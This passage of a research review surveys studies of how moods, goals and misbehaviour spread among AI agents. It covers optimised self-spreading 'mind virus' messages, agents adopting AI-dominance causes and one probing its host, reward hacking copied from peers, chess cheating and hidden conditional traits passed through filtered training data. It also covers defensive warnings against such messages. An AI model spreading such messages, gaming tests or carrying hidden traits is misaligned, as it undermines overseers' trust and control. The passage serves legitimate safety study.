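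They labelled a set of Reddit texts the same way. The agents expressed more joy and trust than the people on Reddit, who were more often neutral and, especially in comments, more often angry. Conflict was about equally common in posts on the two sites, but much rarer in the agents' comments than in people's. The sites also differ in what their users write about. About 57% of the Moltbook posts in the dataset were entries in a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, written in a fixed machine-readable format.

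Conflict was nevertheless more common in threads that began with it. After a post without conflict, 3.6% of comments contained some, compared with 13.7% after a post with conflict. Among replies to early comments, the corresponding figures were 11.1% and 25.9%. Feng and colleagues describe this as emotional contagion, but they measured only insults and confrontation, which a content filter could detect. The result therefore provides little evidence about quieter moods such as worry. Most of the hostile comments received no reply, and the replies to the rest were mostly neutral.

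Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, studied ordinary negative sentiment over a longer period, from January to May. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, but only 30% of replies to negative content were negative, while 53% were neutral. About 20% of all comments were negative, so a negative message raised the chance of a negative reply by only about ten percentage points.

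If each reply depended only on the message before it, that effect would almost vanish at the next step, adding little more than one point. A mood may last longer in real threads, because an agent can read more than one earlier message, but Ben Chaabane and colleagues found little sign of a lasting effect. The sentiment of posts predicted the next day's comments about as well as it predicted the same day's, and they conclude that agents respond mainly to what is in front of them.

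The two studies are compatible. On Moltbook, a hostile start makes further hostility several times more likely, but hostility is so rare to begin with that most replies are still calm. In the crowd simulation, a single frightened agent could set off panic in nearly half the group. One reason for the difference may be that Moltbook agents are not instructed to update their feelings as they read.

### Topic, training and human authors

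None of these figures shows that one agent's mood caused another's. Agents in the same thread usually discuss the same subject, and some subjects tend to be discussed in a particular tone. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found happiness in 44% of Moltbook posts about greetings and community life and 46% of those offering help, but in fewer than 15% of posts on other themes. If one agent introduces itself cheerfully and another welcomes it cheerfully, both may be following the conventions of an introduction.

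The token-trading posts show how a single cause can annoy many agents at once. On 9 February, they made up 96% of everything posted on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts in other communities that discussed the surge in trading posts, and about a third of them complained about it. Agents also complained in 30 communities that the trading posts had never reached, so some annoyance may have spread between communities, but those agents could also have seen the trading posts elsewhere on the site.

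Shared training is harder to rule out as an explanation. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, found that fear was the most common non-neutral emotion in replies, whatever emotion the original post expressed. If agents were copying one another's moods, joyful posts should mostly have drawn joyful replies. Dube and colleagues inspected OpenClaw, the software that runs most Moltbook agents, and attribute much of what the agents write to their identity files, their instructions and the text in their context at the time. They suggest that the agents' distress about their own existence comes from describing themselves in language learned from people.

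Hasan and Shahid (2026), in *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook*, found distinct emotional patterns in different agents, some more stable across contexts than others. If irritable agents tend to join the same discussions, irritability will seem to spread in those threads even if no agent's mood changes.

The measurements are uncertain too. Dube and colleagues found that fear made up 42.6% of the non-neutral emotion on Moltbook, while Feng and colleagues emphasised joy and trust. The two teams used different classifiers, and that choice can greatly affect the results. When Ben chaabane and colleagues tested four sentiment classifiers on 300 Moltbook texts, the best agreed with human labels 84% of the time and the worst 39%.

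Researchers could deal with most of these problems by running their own agents on different models and randomly giving them angry or calm versions of the same post. On Moltbook, they also can't be sure that an agent decided what to write. Feng and colleagues cite Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which concluded that people had started many of the site's viral episodes. Dube and colleagues cite Li's finding that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. If one person controls several accounts in an angry thread, the anger may have come from that person's instructions rather than from other agents.

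## Whether goals spread with the tone that accompanies them

The crowd in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* passed on alarm, and hostile posts on Moltbook drew some hostile replies, but neither result shows whether a goal can spread with a mood. *Mind Viruses* comes closest to testing the two together. Papadopoulos and colleagues spread causes through groups of agents using messages in a strong and rather odd style. They call a cause a "mind virus" if it leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on.

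### Winning over a team

The first experiment used the researchers' team of six coding agents, which ran for 30 turns each. The agent promoting the cause could only send private messages. Two causes were mostly benign (the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over people). To find instructions that spread well, the researchers had a language model rewrite candidates over several rounds and kept those that won over the most agents.

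At the end of a run, each agent learned that its context was about to disappear and had one last chance to write in its memory file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. For the whale cause, an agent that used diving and surfacing only as metaphors for programming scored 0. An agent that just repeated a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, an agent had to go beyond what it had heard, for example by proposing a conservation project of its own.

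The scoring therefore distinguishes a borrowed style from an adopted goal, and the transcripts include both. In the run that led to the whale conservation project, the first agent wrote about whales in ocean imagery and asked what its colleagues had recently brought to the surface. One replied in the same imagery, but about a lesson from its own code. The first agent later assigned a task on recording whale calls, and its colleagues wrote software to interpret the calls and planned to contact researchers. The imagery spread easily, but the work on whales followed messages that named whales and gave instructions for helping them.

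Whether a cause spread depended on the model and the cause. AI dominance spread in teams of DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in teams of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Benign causes spread much more widely. The main exception was DeepSeek, which did not record AI welfare in its memory file, apparently because it was less capable.

The harmful causes also changed what agents did. Gemini agents that took up AI dominance stopped their assigned work, wrote manifestos and discussed getting rid of colleagues that had not joined. In one of 20 runs, an agent probed the cloud service that hosted it.

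Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted the benign causes and rejected the harmful ones, so it was responding to more than a general tone of urgency. However, the messages also differed in style, which may have affected the result. The whale message was warm and intimate, while the one about AI dominance was commanding.

### When the message outlives the cause

The second experiment used chains of up to ten hops. At each hop, two agents met and had ten turns each. The software then erased their contexts, and any agent that had taken up the message then met a new agent. The message could survive only in files, such as the identity file, which the software adds to an agent's starting instructions each time it wakes.

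If each agent carrying the message convinces a share p of the agents it meets, the number of carriers will tend to grow when each meets more than 1/p others. If p is 20%, for example, each carrier would have to meet more than five.

In this experiment, an agent counted as a carrier if its files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if the original cause had disappeared. The researchers tested for the cause separately, with indirect questions. For example, when asked for tips on retiring a fleet of outdated AI agents, an agent that had adopted AI welfare as its cause declined to give any. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2. These questions come closer to testing for a goal than the memory file does, because they put the agent in a new situation. However, a single answer is better evidence of an opinion than of a lasting aim.

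Some messages kept their cause mostly intact over ten hops. Others kept spreading about as well as before while their scores for the cause fell. In one chain, a call for AI rights turned into a custom of treating the next agent as real, with no mention of rights. In another, a message about American dominance became a remark about the agents' dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. Agents blended the message with their default instructions to be helpful, and each retelling tended to make the message more acceptable to the next agent.

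In the American example, the goal disappeared and the dramatic tone faded too. The early message announces a momentous discovery, while the late one reads like a routine note about a log file. A document survived, along with the practice of mentioning it to the next agent. The researchers tracked adoption and the cause at each hop, but not mood, so the chains can't show whether tone or goals usually last longer. They show that a message can keep spreading without its original goal. A researcher who found the same phrases throughout a network therefore could not conclude that the agents shared a goal.

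When a cause lasted, it was generally because the messages included a request that agents copy it word for word, which also let a monitor read it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested messages that asked for a specific action, such as creating a text file with an advertisement in it. Here, what mattered most was where an agent stored the message. The chance of a successful hop is

P(hop) = P(carrier raises it) × P(other agent accepts it, once raised)

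When the message was in the identity file, carriers raised it 77% of the time and the other agent then accepted it about 71% of the time, for an overall acceptance rate of 55%. When it was in some other file, carriers raised it 32% of the time and the other agent then accepted it about 53% of the time, for an overall rate of 17%. Most of the difference came from carriers that never raised the message. They often overlooked the file or dismissed it when they started up, as one would expect if a model works out its goals anew each time from whatever is in its context.

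### A style that helped but was not necessary

The successful messages resembled one another regardless of the cause they promoted. Many were about resonance, echoes, consciousness, and memories that had to survive erasure. Others used the language of official protocols or described agents as nodes in a science-fiction network.

Most of this style came from the model that wrote the messages. To test whether selection had favoured the style because it helped messages spread, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared messages that had done well in selection with the model's first attempts. Selection had not made the style more common overall. Consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of the first attempts and 99% of the successful messages, resonance in 29% and 22%, and talk of a coming convergence in 50% and 14%. When the researchers asked five other models to write such messages, four used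 much the same themes, but Llama 3.3 70B mostly did not.

To test whether the style still helped causes spread, the researchers had a model rewrite the messages without these themes. In teams of Gemini 3 Flash agents, causes spread less well with the rewritten messages. A second set of rewrites, which focused on two of the themes, also did worse than the originals, but usually by less, so some of the loss came from rewriting a carefully selected text at all. Removing the themes reduced the spread of harmful causes the most.

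Results from the chains were similar but less consistent. Over five hops, plain versions of the harmful messages usually did worse than the originals, but the plain version of the message about American dominance did better. Some messages developed from scratch under a ban on the themes also spread well. For messages that requested an action, removing the themes made little difference on average, though it greatly weakened one message with Gemini and strengthened another with Claude Haiku 4.5.

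Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the style may make a harmful cause sound more appealing, so that agents accept it more easily. That would explain why the harmful causes depended on the style more. If so, the style helps agents accept a stated goal but doesn't convey a goal on its own.

Even this modest effect might not come from tone. The style includes claims as well as moods. For example, telling an agent that it will soon lose its memory gives it a practical reason to write things down, even if the message is calm. The rewriting also changed how obvious the purpose of some messages was. In the paper's example on Chinese dominance, the plain version opens with the political claim, while the original is framed as a technical analysis of governance. An agent may have rejected the plain version because it recognised the claim sooner.

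### Melancholy, contemplation and the urge to share

The researchers also looked for the style inside two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B. They had a model write a plain version of each styled message that kept the belief and the aim of spreading it. They took the average difference in internal activity between the two versions as a direction for the style, then compared it with emotion vectors made by Anthropic's method.

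In Gemma, the emotion vectors closest to the style's direction were "overwhelmed", "melancholy", "contemplative", "hopeless" and "sad". In Qwen they were "melancholy", "brooding", "contemplative", "desperate" and "terrified". "Proud" was among the least similar in both. The style therefore has an emotional side, which the two models represent similarly. But the ranking shows only which emotions came closest, and the direction also resembled non-emotional characters such as "oracle" and "echo".

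Papadopoulos and colleagues then steered the models along this direction. They gave each agent an interest, such as books or astronomy, and a tool for messaging other agents, then asked open questions such as "What do you want to do?" The agents sent a message more often as the steering got stronger, until very strong steering made Gemma incoherent. For example, Gemma planned to put together a reading list in a file when it wasn't steered, but wrote to another agent to recommend a novel when it was.

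The researchers acknowledge that the styled messages may have contained stronger appeals to spread them than the plain ones did. The direction might then represent "pass this on" as well as melancholy and mysticism, and that component alone would make steered agents send messages. Steering with the ordinary "melancholy" vector could test this, since Anthropic's method builds it from stories unrelated to spreading ideas.

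If the effect is real, it applies to the sender. The steered agents already had their interests from their instructions, and nobody measured whether the agents they wrote to became interested in astronomy. In the formula for a hop, the style would raise the first probability and leave the second unknown. A gloomy, reflective mood could then help a goal spread because agents in that mood talk to their colleagues more, and the goal would be visible in what they wrote.

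### What stopped the spread

The strongest protection was a short paragraph in an agent's identity file. It warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and told the agent not to comply with any request it was also asked to pass on. Agents with this warning were almost completely immune, and some persuaded the carrier to remove the message from its files.

The researchers tried to develop new messages that would defeat the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 rounds and more than 150 messages, none had spread beyond one hop. Occasionally an agent performed the requested action but refused to pass the request on.

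The warning worked so well partly because every successful message openly asked agents to pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that their method was unlikely to produce subtle messages. A worried tone with no request attached would not match anything in the warning, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would respond to such a tone. But attempts to make the messages less explicit suggest that spreading one without a request would be hard, because agents usually stopped passing on messages that did not clearly tell them to.

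Having a task also protected agents, mainly because carriers focused on their task files and did not mention the message. Agents with no task and an empty identity file were the most susceptible. Adoption also fell considerably when the starting prompt described the setting as a social network, which made agents more suspicious of what they read. A distinctive personality did not reliably protect agents, and one playing a pirate accepted one of the messages in character.

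Susceptibility also varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the action messages even when the researchers planted them in its own identity file, and warned the other agent instead. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so capability alone did not predict resistance.

The conditions in these experiments were unusually favourable to persuasion, since the agents had little else to do and someone was waiting to talk to them. To see whether anything similar had happened in practice, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of 1.4 million Moltbook posts from up to 18 March 2026. They removed the token-trading posts, which left about 700,000, and used keywords and a language model to pick out roughly 2,000 attempts to start something self-spreading. They then looked for later posts that had links, unusual names, wording or meaning in common with these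 attempts.

The study found no clear case of a goal spreading among agents. The most prominent attempt urged agents to post in a particular community and repeat the invitation, but seven accounts that posted at nearly the same times wrote most of the posts. A few other agents joined in, but activity died out soon after the seven stopped. Posts about an agent religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer, though people had also shared the religion's website, so some of the agents may have been following their owners' lead.

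The search began with phrases such as "repost this", so it could only find ideas that came with a request to spread them. It would have missed a goal that spread through mood alone. The result is therefore weaker evidence against that kind of influence than against open campaigns.

The researchers also built a small copy of the site to test their own posts. They found posts that persuaded one agent, but none that reached a second by persuasion. One post invited newcomers to create a file, add a note to their identity files and welcome the next arrival. The agent that accepted it adopted the reflective style common on the site and wrote a long meditation on consciousness and impermanence that mentioned the practical steps only briefly. In this case, a strong shared tone interfered with the spread of a goal.

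### Cheating learned by example

Agents can also pick up misbehaviour without any persuasive message. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents were given programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat by making the faulty test pass.

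In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one that cheated in every round. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

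The gap between 44% and 2% may exaggerate the influence of neighbours, because agents are more likely to cheat on some problems than others. On the other problem in this experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Better evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid changed only what an agent saw. Adding one cheat marked "accepted" to a record of teammates' work raised cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

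The cheating agent's example led to no more cheating when the agent also recommended its approach in the team chat. With the recommendation, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. Vaid did not vary the tone of the recommendation, so a more emotional one might have led more agents to cheat. But cheating was well below its maximum, so a persuasive message could have increased it.

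Vaid's preferred explanation is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the earlier acceptance as a reason for copying. Another possible explanation is that the example gave them working code for a test that no honest solution could pass. Many agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. Both explanations attribute the copying to information in the record rather than to mood.

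It is also doubtful that the agents acquired a new goal. The task already rewarded them for passing the tests, and the example showed them a forbidden way to do so. Some of the effect carried over to new work. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, where the figures were 39% and 32%.

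Anyone who read the code could see the cheat, but detecting it did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Flagging bad examples with a content-based monitor is therefore not enough if other agents can still read them.

Wording may matter more when a strategy passes through several agents. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open-weight models until they cheated on coding tests, then showed their code to other models as reference material. With ten examples from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, cheating increased after the original source was gone. Over the same steps,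 the justifications for cheating that accompanied the code became more frequent and more persuasive.

The justifications may have made later agents more willing to copy, or justifications and copying may both have increased because the agents saw more and more cheating code. Removing the justifications between hops would help separate these explanations. Even if the justifications did encourage copying, they are written in the code as arguments that a reviewer can read and reject. Hu and colleagues found that review by the coder or by a separate agent reduced the number of cheats that got through.

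Examples can also weaken a goal that an agent already has. In a simulated stock-trading task, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models mostly kept to their assigned objective under direct pressure, but several drifted when their context began with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Such a record contains actions and reasoning as well as tone, so here too the receiver could have learned a goal from what the other agent did.

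### Worse company, worse answers

The studies of cheating follow one specific behaviour, but Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, looked for a broader change of character. They had three agents play five-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and two similar games, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In each round, the players exchanged short messages and then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent. The study covered more than 3,500 games and four models.

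In some games, all three players had the same neutral instructions to compete. In others, one player kept those instructions, one was told to value cooperation and honesty, and one was told to win by any means, including lying. Before and after each game, the researchers asked the neutral player yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, such as agreeableness and willingness to manipulate others. A score of 1 meant every answer matched the trait.

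The table shows how the neutral player's score for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people for personal gain, changed over a game. The last two columns come from mixed games in which the researchers added reminders before every turn.

| Model | Three neutral players | Mixed players | Mixed, instructions repeated | Mixed, instructions and trait reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
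| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.19 |

Playing with a malicious agent made DeepSeek and Llama considerably more antisocial, but had almost no effect on the other two models. DeepSeek also drifted when all the players were neutral, so the malicious agent did not cause all of its change. Competition alone may have been enough to shift its answers.

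Repeating the neutral player's instructions often made matters worse. Chang and colleagues argue that the instructions left out traits the model had shown before the game, such as agreeableness. The instructions also described the agent as a competitive player, so repeating them may have encouraged it to compete. By the researchers' criteria, adding statements the model had agreed with beforehand worked better than repetition alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. One such statement was that it is important to treat people with kindness.

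This is the best evidence here for a general change that passes between agents in conversation, but it doesn't show that tone was responsible. The neutral player saw its opponents' moves as well as their messages, and a player that has just lost points to a traitor has good reason to become less trusting. The messages may not even have sounded hostile, since in one published game a player promises to cooperate and then defects. An experimenter could isolate the effect of tone by keeping every move the same and changing only the mood of the messages.

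The questionnaire also doesn't show how deeply the neutral player changed. The player answered with the game still in its context, and a model that has just read five rounds of betrayal may answer as a character who fits that story. Chang and colleagues leave for future work whether their reminders change a model's values or only its surface strategy.

### The comparison nobody has made

In all these experiments, the receiving agents could learn the goals and strategies that spread from something other than tone. They read about the cause, saw the cheating code or experienced the betrayal. On this evidence, tone sometimes helps an openly stated goal spread, especially a harmful one, but there is no sign that tone can convey a goal by itself.

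But the experiments were poorly suited to finding such a case. Papadopoulos and colleagues removed the style from their messages and kept the cause, but they did not test messages that kept the melancholy, urgency or warmth without any statement of the cause. Their memory-file test would also have missed an agent that had begun to favour a cause without writing about it.

A direct test could use a harmless goal, such as preferring trains to planes. An agent with that goal would write to a colleague about an unrelated project, and a filter would remove any mention of travel but keep each message's mood. The colleague would then plan several trips. If it chose trains more often than a colleague that had received calm versions of the same messages, but only when the sender preferred trains, the tone would have carried information about the sender's goal. If a sender that preferred planes produced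 the same shift toward trains, the mood would have changed the colleague's choices without passing on the sender's goal.

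## Traits passed on by text that never mentions them

Text can pass on a preference without mentioning it, at least when the receiving model trains on the text rather than just reading it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. They then trained another copy, the student, on the numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

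The effect also appeared when teachers wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Broadly misaligned teachers passed on some of their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight further tasks, each with a control student trained on a neutral teacher's output. Such controls are important because training on a neutral teacher's output can itself change how likely a model is to name a given animal, according to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026).

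### Paraphrases with a fixed meaning

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can carry a preference when their meaning is held constant. They started with 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about a software update improving a system's performance. They told a teacher model based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a particular animal, and had it paraphrase the sentences. Another model scored how well each paraphrase preserved the original meaning, from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed any that contained words associated with the animal. A second model rechecked the accepted paraphrases and rejected about 2%.

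The researchers then trained one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and another on 10,000 from a teacher with no stated preference. The first student chose the teacher's animal more often than the second did, by 19.1 points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles. The difference was only 2.6 points for elephants and 2.1 for wolves, and the 3.6-point difference for owls was not statistically significant.

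In another experiment, the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted its favourite animal, including one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". Students of the dolphin-loving teacher still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than students of the neutral teacher, and the gain for eagles was 12.8 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults made no significant difference, so repeated mentions of the animals did not cause the effect. Anyone who checked the meaning of this training data would have expected it to make the student like dolphins less.

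Of all the work on subliminal learning, the paraphrasing experiment by Gisler and colleagues comes closest to emotional framing, because the wording varied while the stated meaning stayed the same. They checked the meaning of the paraphrases and found no obvious clues in how often the teachers used particular words, but they did not measure emotional tone. A dolphin-loving teacher may therefore have written slightly warmer sentences. Testing each student on the other animals would help, since a generally warm tone should make eagles more popular as well as dolphins. An experimenter could also train a student on a neutral teacher's paraphrases that were as warm as the dolphin-loving teacher's.

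### A preference carried by choices

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) removed the teacher's wording altogether. Developers often train a model on another model's judgements of which of its answers are better. Here, a neutral student wrote five continuations of each number sequence, and a judge that had been told it loved cats chose between them. Both were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers scored each continuation c by how much the instruction to love cats changed its probability under the judge:

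score(c) = log P(c | judge loves cats) − log P(c | neutral judge)

The researchers labelled the highest-scoring continuation as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then trained the student to favour the preferred ones. On multiple-choice questions, the student's preference for cats rose by 5.47 points relative to a control. When they swapped the labels, it fell by 7.87 points. The sequences were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the labels.

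The effect was weakest for pandas, and results were not always consistent across animals. Training the student only to imitate the preferred sequences reduced the gap between normal and swapped labels from 13.34 points to 1.22. The main experiment also used the judge's exact probabilities, which a judge that only writes its verdict would not reveal.

Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as carrying one bit of information. Picking a best and a worst from five sequences can carry up to about 4.3 bits, because there are 20 possible picks (log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3). That is still very little information per example, and none of it is in the judge's tone, because the student wrote every sequence before the judge saw it.

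### How the trait reaches the student

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns to steer itself. They found a direction for the teacher's trait much as Anthropic found its emotion vectors, by comparing the model's average activity on number sequences when it was told to love cats with its activity under a neutral instruction. They measured the student's change in the same way, by comparing its activity before and after training. As training went on, this change pointed increasingly in the direction of the teacher's trait. In a control student, the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were identical.

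On this account, the shift in activity that makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Training makes the student more likely to write those numbers, partly by shifting its activity in the same direction, and that shift makes it favour cats too. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activity as it wrote, students acquired almost none of the preference. Students did acquire it when the researchers steered a teacher along the direction without telling it to love cats.

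The theory also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired a preference more strongly if steering an untrained model along the corresponding direction could produce that preference. Preferences for the four animals where steering had no effect did not transfer at all.

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) used steering from the start to give the teacher its trait. They tested four small open-weight models with nine animals and eight longer statements, such as "AI is superior to humans". Telling the teacher to love an animal had a clear effect in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Steering worked better than instructions in all four. The student gave the words of the longer statements a higher probability but still rarely said them. A trait could also transfer strongly in one run and hardly at all in another.

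Steering vectors may not explain every case. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found the teacher's steering vector in students of steered teachers, but found no such match in students of teachers that had only been given an instruction. In some cases, the students of instructed teachers had acquired the preference at least as well as the students of steered teachers.

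Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the numbers carry meaningful associations. A teacher with a preference for cats might write more nines, for example, because people say cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the preference, adding random noise to the model's weights before making the teacher and student should have weakened both the associations and the transfer. Instead, noise made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This suggests that the signal depends at least partly on arbitrary quirks that the teacher and student share.

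A mathematical account of a simpler case shows why shared starting weights can help. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, studied small networks that recognise handwritten digits and also have extra outputs with no assigned purpose. The teacher learns the digits, while the student learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. It nevertheless gets better at recognising digits. For a single small training step from the same starting weights, the change in the student's digit scores is roughly

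Δz ≈ c M Mᵀ g

where g is the direction that improved the teacher's scores, c is a positive number and M describes how the shared part of the network connects the digit outputs to the extra ones. The change can't point against g, because gᵀM Mᵀg equals the squared length of Mᵀg, which is never negative. With different starting weights, the two copies of M become different matrices and this guarantee disappears. The proof covers an idealised step in a small network, so it explains why sharing weights helps without showing that language models require it.

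### When the trait is a mood or a style

Blank and colleagues also tried to transmit moods. They told one teacher that it was "deeply romantic and filled with love", had it write only number sequences, then asked the student questions such as which emotion was its strongest. They list love, along with cats and dogs, among the preferences that training can install.

In another experiment, they steered teachers towards happiness or a particular style, and again trained the students only on numbers. A language model then compared the students' ordinary replies with those of the original model. The students behaved as if they had been steered themselves when the teacher's direction strongly affected normal writing, as it did for happiness, concise writing and Shakespearean language. Directions for baby talk and Gen Z slang had little effect on the teacher's writing, and the students did not pick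 up those styles, though they had learned the underlying directions.

Pirate speech transferred too. In one example, where the teacher had written instructions, a student trained only on numbers introduced itself as Captain Jack and used words such as "matey". These results show that a mood or style can pass between models. The hypothesis about tone is instead that a mood in the text can transmit a goal. Blank and colleagues did not test whether the happier student also pursued different outcomes.

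Morgulis and Hewitt tried to recover the teacher's steering vector from the numbers it had written. They were less successful with the statement "Everything is hopeless and the world is going to end" than with the statement about AI superiority. For the hopelessness statement, the recovered vector's similarity to the original was only 0.155 in the Qwen model and 0.478 in the DeepSeek model, compared with 0.968 and 0.912 for the AI superiority statement. The experiment tracked a particular sentence, so it can't show whether the student's general mood changed.

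Another study suggests that a student model can pick up the subject of its teacher's attitude without picking up whether the teacher loved or hated it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated something. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named cats 42% of the time and students of cat-hating teachers 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Students of teachers that loved the colour crimson, however, named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with only 3% for students of teachers that hated it.

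A goal has both a subject and a direction. In the earlier example of two agents dealing with a supplier, a student that acquired only the subject might mention Supplier B more often without trying to use it more or less. Students may also acquire the subject imprecisely. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colours and found that students often became more likely to name related colours as well as the teacher's own.

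### A disposition to cheat at chess

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report the closest result to a transmitted goal in *Beyond Owls*. They used a game in which a model plays a strong chess program and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. They steered a copy of Qwen3.6-27B until it tried to cheat in nearly every game, then had it write 100,000 number sequences.

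Three students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. They won 43.2% of their games. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so neither training on numbers nor steering in general explains the rise. Each student played only 64 games, but all three showed a large increase.

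Cheating at chess resembles pursuing a goal more than naming a favourite animal does, because it takes several steps and can be done in more than one way. But the researchers tested the students in only one kind of game, and the original model already cheated sometimes, so training may have strengthened an existing tendency rather than created a new aim. The students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens at each step, which contain much more information than the numbers it wrote.

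Dubiński and colleagues also transmitted a conditional habit. Their teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences answered such prompts in French 23.5% of the time, and never did so when the prompt contained a man's name or no name. A trait can therefore depend on circumstances that the training data never mentions, which is one thing an agent would need to pursue a goal selectively.

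### Teachers and students from different models

The effect usually weakens or disappears when the teacher and student don't share a base model. Blank and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a cat-loving teacher raised how often it named cats from 2.0% to 67.7%. Training Qwen2.5 models of other sizes on the same numbers changed the rate by between −3.7 and +0.7 points. Preferences also didn't transfer through numbers between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Dubiński and colleagues found that improved letter counting passed between copies of a Qwen model but not from Qwen to Nemotron, though Nemotron could learn the task directly.

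However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that some preferences pass from one model to another. They ran thousands of small experiments with number sequences and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The table gives the share of such students and their median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

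| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

These results show that transfer doesn't require a shared base model, but they don't suggest that transfer between different models is easy. The medians exclude students that did not exceed the controls, and those were the large majority in the last three rows. The models were also small, and the strongest transfer between Pythia models often followed long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

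Tang and colleagues found that traits transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Those probabilities can include the names of animals even when the text doesn't. In a related test with a smaller Pythia model as the teacher and a larger one as the student, almost all the transfer disappeared when the researchers excluded animal names from training. An agent that reads another agent's message does not receive these probabilities.

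Other researchers have used natural language to pass preferences between model families. Gisler and colleagues note that in one such study the filtered text still contained associations with the trait, so a careful reader might have found them.

### Training compared with reading

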